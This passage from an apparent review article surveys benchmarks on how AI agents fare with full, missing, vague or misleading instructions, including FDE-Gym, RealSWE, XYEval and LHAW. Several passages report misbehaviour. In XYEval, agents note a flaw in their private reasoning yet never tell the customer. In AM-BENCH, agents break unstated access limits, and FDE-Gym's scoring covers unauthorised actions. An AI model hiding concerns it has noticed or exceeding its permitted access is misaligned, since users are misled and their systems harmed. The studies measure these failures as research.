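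The agents are also set up differently. Nguyen and colleagues' main model only has to describe an action in words, such as "click the red button", and a second model works out where on the screen to click. On GraceBench, one model does both jobs, so a weak model that often clicks in the wrong place won't benefit much from being told which button to press.

With a limit of 15 actions, the tutorial's gain for Qwen3-VL-8B was 11.6 points, almost the same as with a limit of 50. This suggests that the tutorial doesn't help mainly by preventing wasted actions. If it did, the gain should have been much smaller with the 50-action limit.

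Gemini's tutorials tell the agent where things are as well as what to do, because Gemini could refer to the files, columns and menus on the task's first screen. The online tutorials describe a feature in general terms. On the 110 tasks with both kinds of tutorial, a Qwen3-VL-32B agent with an added step for choosing between candidate actions succeeded 74.5% of the time with the online tutorials and 75.0% with Gemini's. The extra detail about the screen therefore made no measurable difference on everyday software, although it might in less familiar programs.

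Even with directions, agents often failed because they misjudged whether the task was finished. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 failed runs in which the agent had a tutorial and could preview the real screen that each candidate action would produce, and this misjudgment was the most frequent cause of failure.

Agents given only a goal make the kinds of mistakes that directions should prevent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, rewrote step-by-step instructions for desktop tasks as descriptions of the desired outcome. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of 440 such tasks by operating the screen. Of the 80 failures the researchers examined, 61.3% were mistakes in carrying out the procedure, such as doing things in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon. In the other 38.7%, the agent couldn't find or operate the right control. Good directions cover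 the order of steps and the location of controls, but Nguyen and colleagues' agents also stopped too soon when they had a tutorial.

### When directions mislead

The quality of the directions matters as much as their presence, because a poor guide can lead an agent to the wrong page. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes adding guide text to 165 web tasks. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it, for a net gain of six. In some of those 14 tasks the guide was incomplete or irrelevant, and in one the agent set the dates for a report but never ran it.

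On the 20 newly solved tasks, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 without the guide to 8.9 with it, and the number of runs that hit the 25-action limit fell from seven to one. The audit treats this as stronger evidence than the net score, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks because the comparison includes only tasks the agent failed without the guide, and failed runs often continue until the limit. Some of the 34 changes in outcome could also be ordinary variation between runs.

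The benefit can disappear on long tasks. *DocOS* (2026) compares six screen agents with and without documentation for the task. On single-step tasks, documentation raised most agents' success rates from almost zero to nearly 100%. On tasks with more than four steps, almost all of them stayed near zero even with documentation. This is compatible with GraceBench, where directions improved path completion mainly on longer routes, because partial progress can rise while the success rate stays near zero.

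*SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in the business software Salesforce, tests agents with and without a human demonstration of the same or a similar task. Two small models succeeded more often with a demonstration: OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was one of the models that did worse with directions on GraceBench. *SCUBA* nevertheless judges that neither could use the demonstrations effectively. It also notes that agents with already high success rates, such as GPT-5, may have little left to gain.

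Together, the live tests suggest that accurate directions help most when the software is unfamiliar and the agent can carry out the individual steps, and help less when the agent can already work out which steps to take. The evidence for weak agents is contradictory, and differences in software, agent set-up and the form of the directions could each explain why.

### Single actions scored against a recorded path

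Tests of single actions give much more uniform results. They mostly use AndroidControl, the dataset of recorded phone demonstrations. *CRAFT-GUI* (2025) reports AndroidControl scores for a range of models, both with step instructions and with only the goal, alongside the models' success rates on AndroidWorld, where agents complete whole tasks on a live Android system.

| Model | Correct actions, step instruction | Correct actions, goal only | Success in live tasks |
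|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-GUI-32B | 92.7% | 80.3% | 51.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 91.3% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Aguvis-72B | 84.4% | 66.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Claude (computer use) | 19.4% | 12.5% | 27.9% |

Step instructions raised accuracy by 12 to 18 points for the three models that could handle the format well. *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a newer paper, presents a small, fast model that chose the right action 84.1% of the time with the step instruction and 61.0% with the goal alone. A model with more than 16 times as many parameters scored 91.0% with the step instruction and 70.9% without it.

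These large gaps arise partly because single-action tests give the agent the right instruction at each step, so it can't lose its place. A mistake also doesn't affect later tests, because each one starts from the next recorded screen. On GraceBench, the agent receives all the directions at once and has to keep track of its progress. If it taps the wrong item at step two, the direction for step three may no longer match anything on the screen.

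Scoring against a recorded path adds to the uncertainty because the scores are sensitive to how actions are graded and to flaws in the tasks. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) revised how the grader checks the location of an action, which raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score from 61.2% to 71.7%. It then cleaned up the tasks, which raised the score to 76.5%. Across the five models compared, the two changes together added between 11 and 18 points, about as much as the gap between scores with step instructions and scores with goals in the CRAFT-GUI results.

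Single-action scores can also mislead readers about which agents finish tasks. With only the goal, Aguvis-72B chose the recorded action 66.4% of the time and GPT-4o 20.8%, but GPT-4o completed more live tasks, 34.5% against 26.1%. GPT-4o scored zero on the part of the single-action test that checks whether the agent picks the right spot on the screen. That kept its total low with either instruction, so we can infer almost nothing about its ability to plan from the small difference between its two scores. The comparison is loose because the live tasks use different apps and may have used a different agent set-up, but the clear reversal in ranking is a good reason to measure the effect of directions in live runs.

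## Leaving out requirements: what agents lose when rules go unstated

Phone agents on GraceBench did about as well without directions as with them, but withholding the rules that a result must obey lowers scores far more. The clearest evidence is FDE-Gym (October 2026), in which agents improve a simulated customer's software. Yang and colleagues ran 12 models, one of them in two modes, on the same jobs while giving them progressively less information. The average score of the three leading models fell by 0.28 when the rules were removed from the instruction, on a scale where an expert's solution scores about 1. Making the request vague and then misdirected lowered it by only another 0.04.

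### A drilling company's request

"FDE" stands for forward-deployed engineer, a vendor's engineer who works inside a customer's organisation. Industry experts adapted 20 scenarios from real projects, then made 95 tasks by changing key facts, such as which rule is out of date.

In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants an AI success story for the November board meeting. The request is for a daily summary email and a chat box called "Ask your wells". The system that assigns causes to downtime is off limits because it is already running.

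An agent could build both features perfectly and earn the company nothing. The company can claim credit for downtime that its contractor causes, but a keyword-based script wrongly attributes some hours to the contractor. The contractor disputes at least one line every month, which suspends that month's credit. To fix this, the agent has to change the system that the vice president declared off limits. It also has to find the relevant rule in the contract, check its meaning with a cost engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week.

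The table shows what each of the four instruction levels contains. The example wording is invented except in the last row, which paraphrases the vice president's request.

| Level | What the instruction contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules given (L0) | The real problem, the rules and constraints, and how the result is scored | "Correct the downtime script. Under the contract, these causes count against the contractor. This manager must approve changes. Your score depends on the hours you assign correctly." |
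| Problem stated (L1) | The real problem | "Correct the downtime script so that the contractor stops disputing our claims." |
| Vague request (L2) | A rough but correct direction | "We should be getting more out of our downtime claims." |
| Sponsor's request (L3) | What the customer originally asked for | "Build a summary email and a chat box. Leave the downtime system alone." |

At every level, the agent has a copy of the customer's system, its documents and past data, and a staff directory, and it can message scripted employees. It can therefore find the missing rules, although some documents are out of date and some employees are mistaken.

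### How the score works

Each customer has its own measure of success. For the drilling company, it is the number of downtime hours that the system correctly assigns to the contractor. The grader runs the agent's system on data that the agent has not seen (90 drilling reports, in this case) and compares the improvement with the one from an expert's solution:

*U* = (agent's result − unchanged system's result) / (expert's result − unchanged system's result)

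Suppose the unchanged system correctly assigns 20 hours, the expert's solution 120 and the agent's 90. Then *U* = 70/100 = 0.70. The grader subtracts a penalty, *C*, for using the customer's time on messages, trial runs or days of waiting. If the penalty is 0.14, the final score is *S* = *U* − *C* = 0.56. A task counts as resolved if it scores 0.8 or above, so this one would not be resolved.

Scores can be negative, because a bad system can leave the customer worse off than before. If the agent causes an incident, such as taking an unauthorised action, it gets no credit for any improvement but is still penalised for any loss. An agent that does exactly what the sponsor asked scores at most 0.2, unless the request is both correct and complete. When it is, the literal solution must score at least 0.95, so an agent can't do well by distrusting every customer.

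### What the missing rules cost

Yang and colleagues compared the four levels on the 20 original tasks, with three runs at each. These are the average scores for seven of the models:

| Model | Rules given | Problem stated | Vague request | Sponsor's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
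| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The three leading models scored 0.73 to 0.82 with the rules and 0.39 to 0.62 without them. The 95% interval for their average drop is 0.17 to 0.39, so the loss is clear even with only 20 tasks. Removing the rules also lowered the score of every other configuration, by between 0.14 and 0.43.

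The figure of 0.28 may understate the typical loss, because Yang and colleagues chose the three "leading" models by their results on the sponsor's request, which favours models that cope well without the rules. GPT-6.1 Sol, which narrowly missed the group, beat two of its members when it had the rules but lost 0.43 without them. Some of the fall could also come from agents not knowing what to optimise, since the step removes both the rules and the fullest instruction's explanation of how the grader scores the result.

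The loss comes partly from worse software and partly from a larger penalty for contact. Before the penalty, the leading models' systems achieved 0.63–0.80 of the expert's improvement, down from 0.81–0.90. The models also asked more questions, 11.3–13.0 per task, up from 3.9–7.0, and the penalty rose from 0.07–0.10 to 0.18–0.24. These ranges imply that worse systems account for about 0.14 to 0.17 of the 0.28 loss, and extra contact for the remaining 0.11 to 0.14.

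It is debatable whether the second part of the fall should count. The charges are meant to reflect what employees' time is worth, but the agent isn't told that asking questions will lower its score. A customer who doesn't mind answering a dozen questions would see roughly half the fall. The charge also greatly reduces the number of tasks that count as resolved. Working from the sponsor's request, GPT-6 Astra built systems that scored at least 0.8 on 36 of the 95 tasks before the charge, but on only nine after it.

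Learning the rules didn't guarantee a good system either. Across all 95 tasks, with the sponsor's request, the leading models obtained 72% to 85% of the key facts that the grader tracks from conversations with employees. In the 73 cases where one of these models obtained every key fact, its system averaged 0.66 of the expert's improvement and reached 0.8 in only 27. Even when the instruction supplied every rule, no model scored above 0.82 on the original tasks. Some of what looks like a failure to discover requirements is therefore ordinary difficulty in building the system.

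Yang and colleagues were surprised that vague and misdirected requests caused only a small loss, because they had expected agents that misunderstood the problem to build the wrong thing. They suggest that agents forced to search for the rules will also find out what the customer needs. The evidence for the small loss is weaker than the evidence for the large one. The 95% interval for the small loss runs from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.14, and for an individual model the loss could be as large as 0.25.

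Several weaker models lost more at these later steps. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.15 to 0.06 between the stated problem and the sponsor's request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from −0.11 to −0.25. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 0.20 to 0.28, so weakness alone doesn't explain the pattern. Some weak models barely investigated. Mistral Small 4 asked 0.7 questions per task on the sponsor's request and obtained 6% of the key facts. On 51 of the 95 tasks, its system was worse than the one it replaced.

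### Which missing facts matter to coding agents

FDE-Gym removes all the rules at once, so it can't show which kinds of missing information reduce an agent's success most. Two projects from 2025 had already varied the content of coding requests, but they also changed several kinds of information together. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, used patterns from real developers' conversations to rewrite existing coding tasks as more natural requests. *RealSWE* points out that these rewrites changed several properties of a task at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any change in success.

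*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) studied a simpler problem, in which a language model writes a single function without acting in an environment. Its framework, PartialOrderEval, has 41 prompts for each problem. The shortest contains only the function's name and inputs, plus any code it needs to run. The longest adds a full description of a correct solution, and the rest use summaries or excerpts of that description. On everyday Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% with no description, 80% with a 50-word summary and 86% with 100 words. Parallel programming problems needed far more detail. The model solved 48% of them with no description, 80% with 200 words and 97% with the full description.

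Those gains do not measure the value of requirements alone. The long prompts include requirements for handling unusual inputs, but they also describe the solution step by step. Zi and colleagues also rewrote the full descriptions until this same model solved nearly every problem with them, which partly explains its high score at full detail. The useful finding is that detail stops helping at different points for different tasks.

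*RealSWE* (August 2026) separates the kinds of information. It takes 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, comprising 192 bug fixes and 189 requests for new features. GPT-5.4 sorts the text of each bug report into five fields:

- the problem
- the desired behaviour
- the steps that reproduce the bug
- the software environment
- anything else, such as links and dates

A feature request has three fields, which cover the feature itself, the motivation for it and anything else. Because the fields are separate, the researchers can drop one and leave the rest of the task unchanged. GPT-5.4 also rewrites the text in the casual, imperative style of real users.

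In the realistic version of the benchmark, each request contains only the problem or the problem and some miscellaneous details, like 88% of real requests. One such request reads, "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing," followed by the error message. Seven models attempted both versions of all 381 tasks, three times each:

| Model | Original instruction | Realistic request | Change in points |
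|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

All seven agents did worse when requirements were left out, by 6.4 points on average. The loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7). The agents hardly searched any harder to make up for the missing information. Six took more steps, but the average increase across all seven was only about 2%.

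MiMo V2.5 Pro also moved from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the evidence for this change is thin. In the table, MiMo goes from 1.0 point behind Qwen to 0.5 ahead. *RealSWE* reports a larger shift of 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3) when a task counts as solved only if at least two of its three runs succeed. MiMo gained on Qwen by both methods, but the two models are so close that a buyer might reasonably choose on price. On realistic requests, MiMo cost 6.5 cents per task and Qwen cost 16.1.

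The most informative experiment removes one field at a time. The next table shows its average results for four models and how often each field appears in practice.

| Information | In real requests | In benchmark tasks | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% | Success fell 8.0 points |
| Reproduction steps (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% | Fell less than 1 point |
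| Software environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% | Rose less than 1 point |
| Motivation (new features) | 8.9% | 96.1% | Fell 3.4 points |

A likely reason for the uneven results is that an agent can often recover some missing facts by inspecting the software environment and trying to trigger the bug, but the desired behaviour may be known only to the user. If a program crashes on an empty file, the user could want an error message, an empty result or a default value, and the code may not show which.

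Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the scores of all four models by 7.1 to 8.9 points. Scores also fell when two of the models ran with other combinations of fields. The evidence that motivation matters is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points without it, but the other three models lost only 1.8 to 2.8. *RealSWE* suggests that motivation matters less because a feature request already describes what the new feature should do.

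Rewording a formal report as a casual request had little effect when all the information was kept. Success on bug fixes didn't change on average, and success on features fell by 1.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Users therefore don't need to write in a benchmark's formal style, but a sentence about what should happen instead of the bug is worth adding. Such sentences helped by 3.8 to 6.1 points more than miscellaneous details did.

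In some of these failures, the agent may have made a sensible choice that the unchanged hidden tests reject, but *RealSWE* doesn't measure how many. As an important safeguard, it supplies the function names and signatures that accompany many SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whatever the request leaves out. Deng and colleagues removed these along with the requirements, which may partly explain why their agents' performance fell more, although the models and tasks also differed.

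The study also did not test the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They may lose fewer points because they are better at inferring what a user wants, or more points because they start with higher scores. Among the seven models tested, the stronger ones generally lost more points.

### Updates that the user expects but doesn't list

Some unstated requirements follow from the request. Someone who raises the price of one item on an invoice also expects the total to change. *Pixels or Code?* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make these linked updates, using VAO-Bench, a set of 1,573 edits to pictures of charts, diagrams, webpages and documents. The model sees the picture and a short instruction. An AI judge scores whether the model made the requested change, made the linked updates and left everything else the same.

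In one task, the model is given a dashboard of customer orders and asked to lower a threshold from $50 to $40. The short instruction mentions only the threshold. The explicit version adds that two orders, for $43 and $45, are no longer at risk, and that this reduces the number of at-risk orders from three to one and the revenue at risk from $126.50 to $38.50. It also lists the labels and highlighting to change.

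Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of instruction on 316 tasks:

| Model and condition | Requested changes | Linked updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, short instruction | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-2, explicit instruction | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, short instruction | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, short instruction and source code | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, explicit instruction | 0.92 | 0.89 |

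Listing the linked changes in the instruction raised GPT-Image-2's score on those changes from 0.55 to 0.87. GPT-Image-2 edits the picture directly, whereas DeepSeek-Flash writes code that draws a new one. DeepSeek-Flash gained far more from the explicit instruction than from the picture's true source code, so reconstructing the picture was not its main difficulty. Guo and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer which other elements must change.

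The explicit instruction also supplies the new values for those elements, so the model no longer has to recalculate the revenue or check each order against the threshold. The instruction comes from the same construction records as the judge's scoring points, which makes it close to an answer key. In a fairer test of whether models notice linked changes, the instruction would state that the totals and risk flags need updating and leave the calculations to the model.

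Neither model in this comparison is an agent in the full sense, because each produces its result without testing and revising it. Guo and colleagues also ran five tool-using agents, but only with the short instructions. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol working through OpenAI's Codex software, scored 0.70 for linked updates on the whole benchmark, compared with 0.66 for the same model without tools. Being able to check its work helped the model a little, but it still left out many of the implied changes.

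### Requests that point to the wrong problem

Programmers use the term "XY problem" for a request that, like the vice president's, asks for the wrong solution. FDE-Gym found that such requests reduced leading models' performance only slightly, whereas *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports relative losses of up to 46.7%.

XYEval starts from existing benchmarks and adds a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task. An AI model usually writes the suggestion after seeing the correct answer. For a command-line task, the suggestion might be "I think you need to update sshd_config", a settings file unrelated to the fault. The original instruction stays in place, so the agent loses no information and can succeed by ignoring the suggestion.

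The table shows the relative change in score for three of the five models tested.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | −46.7% | −9.1% | −24.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | −30.8% | −16.2% | −16.5% |
| MCP-Atlas (use of many tools) | −26.2% | −6.0% | −20.6% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −25.9% | −11.2% | −22.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −11.2% | −8.7% | −15.9% |
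| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | −10.9% | −16.1% | −20.5% |

The largest drop is on Terminal-Bench, from 67.4% to 36.0%. The comparison between models there is not quite even, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the bad suggestions for its own test, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them for Claude and GPT-5.5. A model may be especially likely to follow mistaken suggestions that it wrote itself.

The two benchmarks' results are closer than their headline figures make them look, because XYEval reports relative losses and FDE-Gym reports points on its own scale. The leading models lost 0.04 points on FDE-Gym, about 8% of their average score when the instruction stated the real problem. The upper end of the interval for that loss, 0.14, is about 29% of the same score. Claude Opus 4.8's losses on XYEval, between 6% and 16%, are well within that interval.

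Yang and colleagues' explanation for the remaining difference is that an agent in a full customer project has access to documents, data and employees that can contradict a mistaken sponsor. In the drilling scenario, the records contain the disputed claims regardless of what the vice president says about them.

Some of XYEval's results support this. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues instructed agents to always follow the misleading suggestion. The agents still solved 50.2% to 60.6% of the tasks, because they could see from running the project's tests that the suggestion had not worked. Access to such evidence isn't always enough, however. Terminal-Bench also lets agents run commands and examine the system, yet it produced the largest loss.

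Agents sometimes notice a problem but don't mention it to the customer. In the customer-service tasks, a simulated traveller might insist that an upgrade to business class will solve an unrelated problem. The models' private reasoning recorded a flaw or a conflict with company policy in 92.1% of runs on average, but the agent never raised it with the customer in 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on which of three Gemini models was used. The simulated customers accept correction in this version of the test, so mentioning the problem would often have been enough. When Wu and colleagues made the customers argue back, most losses grew by a few points.

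A general instruction to watch for misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 46.7% to 18.3%, but did not reduce its loss on SWE-bench Verified. Naming the exact suggestion to distrust cut the Terminal-Bench loss to 3.3%. No real user could give that warning, but the result confirms that the bad advice caused most of the loss.

Other differences could also help explain why FDE-Gym's losses are smaller. XYEval's suggestions are deliberately wrong, but some of FDE-Gym's sponsors ask for the right thing. FDE-Gym's leading models are also newer. GPT-5.5, which appears in both studies, lost more than half its already low FDE-Gym score when it received the sponsor's request instead of a clear statement of the problem.

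XYEval and FDE-Gym also start from different instructions. XYEval adds bad advice to an instruction that looks complete, so an agent has little reason to investigate before acting on it. FDE-Gym makes its comparison after the rules have been removed, when agents are already questioning employees and reading documents. Adding a misleading suggestion to FDE-Gym's fullest instruction would show whether this searching protects agents from bad advice.

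## Letting the agent ask for what is missing

If only the user knows a missing requirement, the agent should ask for it. Benchmarks can test this by adding a simulated user, usually a language model that is given the missing facts and reveals them when asked. With the instruction "Set an alarm for every Saturday," the agent has to notice that the time is missing, ask for it, and then use the answer, such as 6 a.m., to set the alarm.

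To measure the value of asking, researchers run each task with the full instruction, with a shortened one, and with the shortened one plus a simulated user who can answer questions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with full instructions, 30% with short ones, and 60% when it can ask. Asking has then recovered half of the 60 points lost by shortening the instructions. The agent may have failed to recover the rest because it didn't ask, asked about the wrong thing, or didn't use the answer it received.

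### Finding the facts that matter

*LHAW*, published in February 2026, describes a method for turning existing tasks into this kind of test. A language model splits the instruction into small pieces of information, such as a file name or a date range, and rates each one from 0 to 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right one. The method then ranks the pieces:

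priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a file that the agent must create scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent cannot find the right one in its environment. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

These ratings are only predictions, so the researchers remove one or two pieces, run agents on the shortened task several times and sort it by what happens:

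- Outcome-critical: every run fails.
- Divergent: some runs succeed, but they don't all end the same way.
- Benign: the agent reliably succeeds without the missing piece.

They discard a fourth class, new tasks, in which the shortened instruction describes a different but valid task. Thirteen office tasks yielded 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

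An agent's success also depends on whether a fact is deleted or made vague. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the results when the researchers deleted pieces from the office tasks, but on only 19.2% when they replaced the pieces with vague phrases such as "the file". *LHAW* suggests that agents may notice when information is missing but make a confident assumption about a vague phrase.

The final set has 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. The simulated user answers questions about the removed pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything else. The table shows results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools. A task counts as a success if any of three runs succeeds.

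| Model | Full instruction | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions restored between 43% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 67% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the lost success. The true shares are probably a little higher, because the researchers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three runs. This guarantees those models a score of 100% with the full instructions, but they would probably miss a few tasks if they tried again.

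Most of the gain from letting agents ask came from the outcome-critical tasks, where they needed the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks rose from 14% to 70%. On the 20 benign tasks, where agents had little to gain from asking, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95% to 85%.

Letting agents ask questions recovered less of the lost success on the other two benchmarks. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software firm, average success was 66% with full instructions, 30% with shortened ones, and 37% when agents given the shortened ones could ask questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 91%, 73% and 79%. Most of that gain came from GPT-5.2, which asked questions in 81% of its runs and saw its success rate rise from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

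Frequent questions take up the user's time, however. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run. Agents can adjust if they know how valuable the user's time is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its prompt described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. Its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. FDE-Gym, by contrast, penalizes agents for asking questions, but its agents are not told about the penalty.

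### Obtaining requirements and turning them into code

ICAE-Bench (July 2026) examines more closely what happens after the agent gets its answers. Peng and colleagues give a coding agent a product request and ask it to build the whole program from scratch. For each of 480 working open-source projects in 12 programming languages, they write a full requirements document, averaging about 6,800 tokens (words or parts of words). They then write three vaguer versions. The vaguest is a note of under 400 tokens, the middle one restores some of the missing points, and the fullest omits only a few details. Hidden tests check the program's output for given inputs, so the agent can organise the code in any way.

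The agent may ask the simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user matches each question to answers the researchers stored in advance and returns up to three of them, or a fixed reply if nothing matches, so it can't invent requirements. It has no access to the original code or the hidden tests, so it can't leak them.

When the request was vaguest and agents could ask questions, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall pass rate, at 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 37.2%. The other four models scored 27.0% or less. These rates are shares of test cases passed. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 programs passed every test.

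Peng and colleagues divide the problem into two gaps, obtaining the requirements and turning them into working code. To separate them, they made a version that adds every stored question and answer to the vaguest request before the agent starts. Failures with this version therefore can't be caused by the agent forgetting to ask a question.

This comparison covered 50 of the smaller projects. Four of the six models did best with the full document. They did worse with the supplied answers, even though those answers contained everything the models could have learned by asking. A coherent document was apparently easier to build from than separate replies. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, but MiniMax-M2.5 passed only 2.8% of test cases on these projects even when it could ask, so its exception means little.

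More questions didn't reliably help either. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of test cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. Raising the limit from 8 to 24 increased the share of hidden requirements it obtained from 57.9% to 71.4%, but more of its questions also went unmatched. Across all 480 projects, GPT-5.5 obtained more requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but scored a point lower.

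The largest improvement came from changing the form of the information. Peng and colleagues put ready-to-run example test files in GLM-5.1's workspace, and its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could already have obtained the same examples by asking, and it obtained slightly fewer of the hidden requirements than before. Peng and colleagues credit the immediate feedback, since an agent that can run tests can see what is broken and fix it. That is plausible, but the files also give the agent every example, whereas an agent that has to ask may get only some of them. The improvement may therefore come from both the feedback and the more complete set of examples.

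Other studies have also found that agents can ask for missing information and still not use the answer well. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models questioned a simulated user about 341 games, small apps and websites and then wrote a requirements document. The models that questioned most effectively didn't always write the best documents. Running a model inside a coding tool improved its questions but not its documents. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks for users with different personas, agents asked about an omitted requirement 33 times on information tasks, but the result met that requirement only 10 of those times.

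### How far to trust a simulated user

Changing the simulated user can affect the result as much as changing the agent. In ICAE-Bench, Peng and colleagues replaced only the model that matches the agent's questions to stored answers. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the matching, GLM-5.1 obtained 75.2% of the hidden requirements and passed 27.4% of the test cases. When DeepSeek-V3.2 did it, GLM-5.1 obtained fewer of the requirements (63.8%) but passed more of the test cases (37.4%).

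Simulated users who compose their own replies cause further problems. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent can still complete the task and earn full marks, but the run no longer tests whether the agent would have asked for the number.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real people on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones.

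Stored answers prevent the simulated user from volunteering facts, but they also make it more consistent than real users, who may be vague or change their minds. Chen and colleagues built three personas from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. Exchanges with the expert persona were short and productive, while those with the vague one were longer and yielded little. New requirements often appeared late, when a simulated user changed the request, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them.

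### Models and the software around them

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) never answer the agent's questions in *AM-BENCH*, so they don't have to choose a simulated user. Their benchmark, published in October, has 48 command-line and office tasks. Each task has a full instruction and six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instruction is to report a file's line count. In the ambiguous version, the agent has to provide a suitable summary. The version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to produce.

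The researchers tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages what the model sees and carries out its actions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored completion and compliance with the task's restrictions separately, and counted a run as a success only if it passed both. The last column of the table is their estimate of success if the user had answered.

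| Instruction | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
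| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal or context was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as with the full instruction but broke the rules. A benchmark that measured only completion would have scored agents slightly higher with unclear constraints than with the full instruction.

The zero in the last row is harsh, because the grader enforces restrictions that aren't in the instruction. An agent might reasonably suspect that it should leave a store of credentials alone, but it can't know every access rule. The result is better evidence of agents failing to check for unstated limits than of disobedience.

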